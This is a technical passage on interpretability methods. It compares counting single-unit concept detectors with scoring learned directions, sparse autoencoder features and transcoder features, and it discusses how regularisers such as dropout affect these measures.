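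Applied to a baseline and its regularised versions, the method could separate the three explanations for a missing detector. These are invented scores for "lamp":

| Network | Best unit, conv5 | Combination, conv5 | Combination, conv4 | Lamp is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 | |
| Version 1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 | mixed |
| Version 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.31 | moved to conv4 |
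| Version 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 | lost from both |

To tell these cases apart, the pixel-marking method needs to combine the units' raw activations. It currently turns each unit into ones and zeros first, which discards information that a mixed concept depends on. A randomly rotated baseline would then probably get lower combination scores, even though rotation removes no information. With raw activations, the learned weights can cancel the rotation. This makes the rotated baseline a good test of the code, because its unit count should fall and its combination scores should stay the same.

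### Finding directions without labels

Learning a combination of units for each concept requires labels. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas search for a better set of axes without labels in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023). They reason that any one position in an image shows only a few concepts, so only a few directions should be active there if the axes are good. They look for the rotation of the original units' axes that comes closest to this.

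The main term in their training objective is the entropy of the activity at each position. At a lamp in network Q, both units are equally active. If the method scores their activity as 0.9 and 0.9, the entropy is 1 bit. Rotating back to separate lamp and bed axes might give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits. Other terms ensure that every position activates some direction strongly and that every direction is used.

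They then label the new directions by overlap score on Broden's training images and score the labelled directions on held-out images. They summarise each set of directions with two totals, neither of which needs a cut-off. S¹ is the sum of all the scores, and S² is the sum of only the best score for each distinct label.

In the last convolutional layers of a ResNet18 and a VGG16 with batch normalisation, S¹ was clearly higher for the learned directions than for the units. S² rose notably in the ResNet18 but hardly changed in the VGG16. Scores also improved in an AlexNet and a GoogLeNet. Doumanoglou and colleagues show these results in charts without values.

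Some of the rise in S¹ could come from the activation thresholds. The single units used the usual threshold, the top 0.5% of activations, while the learned directions used thresholds fitted during the search. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, a unit active on 0.5% can score at most 0.10, while a direction active on 5% could score 1. A fair comparison needs the same threshold rule for both.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also tried a supervised set of 660 directions, one for each object or part, in a layer with 512 units. This set scored higher than the learned rotation on S² but lower on S¹, because the rotation often assigned several directions to one concept.

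A rotation gives as many directions as there are units, so both networks in a regulariser comparison have the same number. If the regularised network's unique count matches the baseline's after each network gets its own learned rotation, the regulariser had mixed the concepts across units. If the count is still lower, the concepts may have been lost or moved, or they may lie along directions that are not at right angles, which no rotation can separate.

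Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, find and score directions without concept labels. In a 256-unit layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged each unit's activation over the image, then grouped the images with K-means, a standard clustering method. The centre of each cluster gives a direction. Its score is the average similarity of its five most activating images, according to a model of visual similarity.

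The cluster directions scored higher than the single units. Their mean score was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, which also scored higher than the units. The scale is arbitrary, and higher is better. Results were about the same with 128, 256 and 512 clusters.

Klindt and colleagues also added together the activations of the two units in every possible pair. Most sums were less interpretable than the better unit of the pair, but a good number were more interpretable. With 32,640 pairs, some of the most interpretable sums probably scored that high by chance.

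The cluster directions had the same kind of advantage in an untrained network. K-means groups images with similar activations, and even random weights give similar activations to images with similar colours. Training shifted what the directions had in common from colour towards object class.

A researcher could apply this method to two networks by computing the advantage of directions over units in each and subtracting the advantage in an untrained copy. A larger remainder in the regularised network would suggest more mixing, but it would not show which concepts had been mixed or whether others had been lost.

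### Why directions are hard to count

Counting interpretable directions instead of interpretable units does not give a fixed total. A layer with 256 units has an unlimited number of directions, so the count depends on how many the researcher looks for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a layer can carry more features than it has dimensions, so stopping at 256 would not be right either.

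In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how the total grows. They studied transcoders, which imitate a layer of a language model using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Features found with both seeds |
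|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 |
| 1 million | 22,000 |

The dictionary grew about thirtyfold, while the number of repeatable features only slightly more than doubled. Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary were repeatable.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that training with different seeds can produce different features, and that the differences seem to grow with scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even with a fixed dictionary, several combinations of features can describe the same activations equally well. According to *SAEBench* (2025), larger dictionaries generally make single features more interpretable but can make them worse at isolating a concept.

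Comparing two networks therefore requires training dictionaries of the same size and sparsity on each, with several seeds, and counting only the features that recur across seeds. The dictionaries' reconstruction errors should also be similar, since a regulariser could make activations easier to reconstruct.

Another approach is to measure how evenly a network uses its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share p of the total activation. The number of effective features is

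$$
F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}
$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6, so rarely used features add little to the total.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered F. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) offers a possible reason. It treats dropout as noise that erases a fraction D of the neurons, so a layer can reliably transmit only about 1 − D times as much information as before. At 50% dropout, half the capacity goes to redundancy. A network might then represent fewer features and spread each over more units, so a lower unit count under dropout could reflect both lost and mixed concepts. F is a single number without labels, so it doesn't show which concepts were affected.

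Supervised probes look for one direction per labelled concept, so nobody has to choose the number of directions, but they can find a concept that the network doesn't use. With 256 weights and a constant, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 257 images perfectly, so its accuracy on those training images isn't evidence that the network represents the concept. Good accuracy on held-out images shows that the network carries the information, but even an untrained network can carry enough information about colour for a probe to find it.

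A researcher can test whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept's direction from the activations and checking which predictions get worse. If removing the lamp direction worsens the "hotel room" prediction as much in the regularised network as in the baseline, both networks rely on that direction.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have compared single neurons with learned directions most extensively in language models, and the results differ. Most of these comparisons concern the MLP, the part of each block in which every neuron has its own activation function.

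*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random sparse autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable and more specific.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached a similar conclusion for the parts of Gemma-2 that are active when it recalls facts. They scored each unit by the correlation between its real activations and another language model's predictions of them. Features averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the average for neurons. Setting the chosen features to zero also reduced the probability of the right answer about 1.9 times as much as zeroing the chosen neurons. The best features came from a point just after the MLP, but features learned from the MLP's own activations were about as interpretable, so the difference in location does not explain the gap in interpretability scores.

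Neurons do better in studies of how a model produces an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects when all other units are fixed at their average values. About 200 MLP neurons, read directly after the activation function, were enough for near-perfect results. This set was as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features. Sets chosen from the MLP's output, where no activation function acts on the separate coordinates, had to be about 100 times larger.

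*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating the variables a model computes with, also found no advantage for sparse autoencoder features over ordinary dimensions. Directions learned with supervision did best, so combining dimensions helped, but the autoencoders had not learned the right combinations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features from small groups of neurons that are active together. These were better than sparse autoencoder features at steering a model's text towards a concept, and about as good at detecting one. Here too, the researcher chooses the number of features, which ranged from 100 to 400 in their experiments.

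Shabalin and Piotrowski's results help explain the disagreement. At their highest activations, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but they were clearly less interpretable across their full activation range. Many transcoder features also each nearly copied a single neuron, and in late layers these near copies accounted for over half of all feature activity. Near copies also made up most of the features that recurred across seeds.

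The transcoders found some concepts that no neuron isolates. The best feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, while the best neuron did so for almost none. Yet a probe using one neuron separated texts with the phrase from other texts almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.988 out of 1. A neuron can thus predict a concept well while responding most strongly to something else.

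Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. If image networks behave like the language models in these studies, that is the range where units look most interpretable, and a regulariser that made weaker activations more mixed could leave the count unchanged. None of the studies compares training with and without a regulariser, so they are more relevant to the choice of measure than to the effects of dropout or batch normalisation.

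### Using both scores

Reporting a direction-based score alongside the unit count can narrow down why two networks' counts differ. A suitable score is the average performance of the learned combinations of neurons on held-out data, using raw activations and the same concepts and probe settings for both networks.

| | Direction-based score unchanged | Direction-based score down |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit count down** | The layer still represents the concepts, but fewer of them align with single units. | A linear readout finds less in this layer. Concepts may be lost, moved or stored in a nonlinear form. |
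| **Unit count unchanged** | There is no sign of a change in either respect. Units may still have become more polysemantic. | Concepts with their own detectors have held up, while concepts spread over several units have weakened or moved. |

"Unchanged" has to mean that the confidence interval across seeds excludes any difference large enough to matter.

Totals can also hide opposite changes, so it is better to compare concepts one by one. Suppose the baseline network has detectors for 60 concepts and the regularised network has them for 40, having lost detectors for 25 concepts and gained them for 5. Learned combinations of neurons still detect 18 of those 25 concepts as well as before, but do clearly worse on the other 7. Most of the fall then comes from concepts being spread over several neurons, and only the 7 could be lost or moved.

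Repeating the measurement in other layers shows whether those 7 have moved. This matters most for dropout on conv5, where the network's reliance on single units shifted to conv4. AlexNet's conv5 receives its input only from conv4, so if a linear readout can detect beds in conv4 but not in conv5, the network may still use the concept by combining it in conv5 with other evidence for "bedroom".

### When to count single units

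The count of single units is still the right measure when the claim is about single units. Someone who labels a layer unit by unit will find fewer concepts in a network that mixes them, even if a probe could recover every one. The count also matters to someone who wants to disable a unit and see which classes lose accuracy, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did with the bed unit in conv5. In network Q, switching off u would remove part of the signal for lamps as well as beds.

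Counting units also has practical advantages. The number of units is fixed, nobody has to train a probe or a dictionary, and measuring the same network twice with the same code gives the same units. Directions can also be read and removed, but someone has to find them first, so the result depends partly on how they were found.
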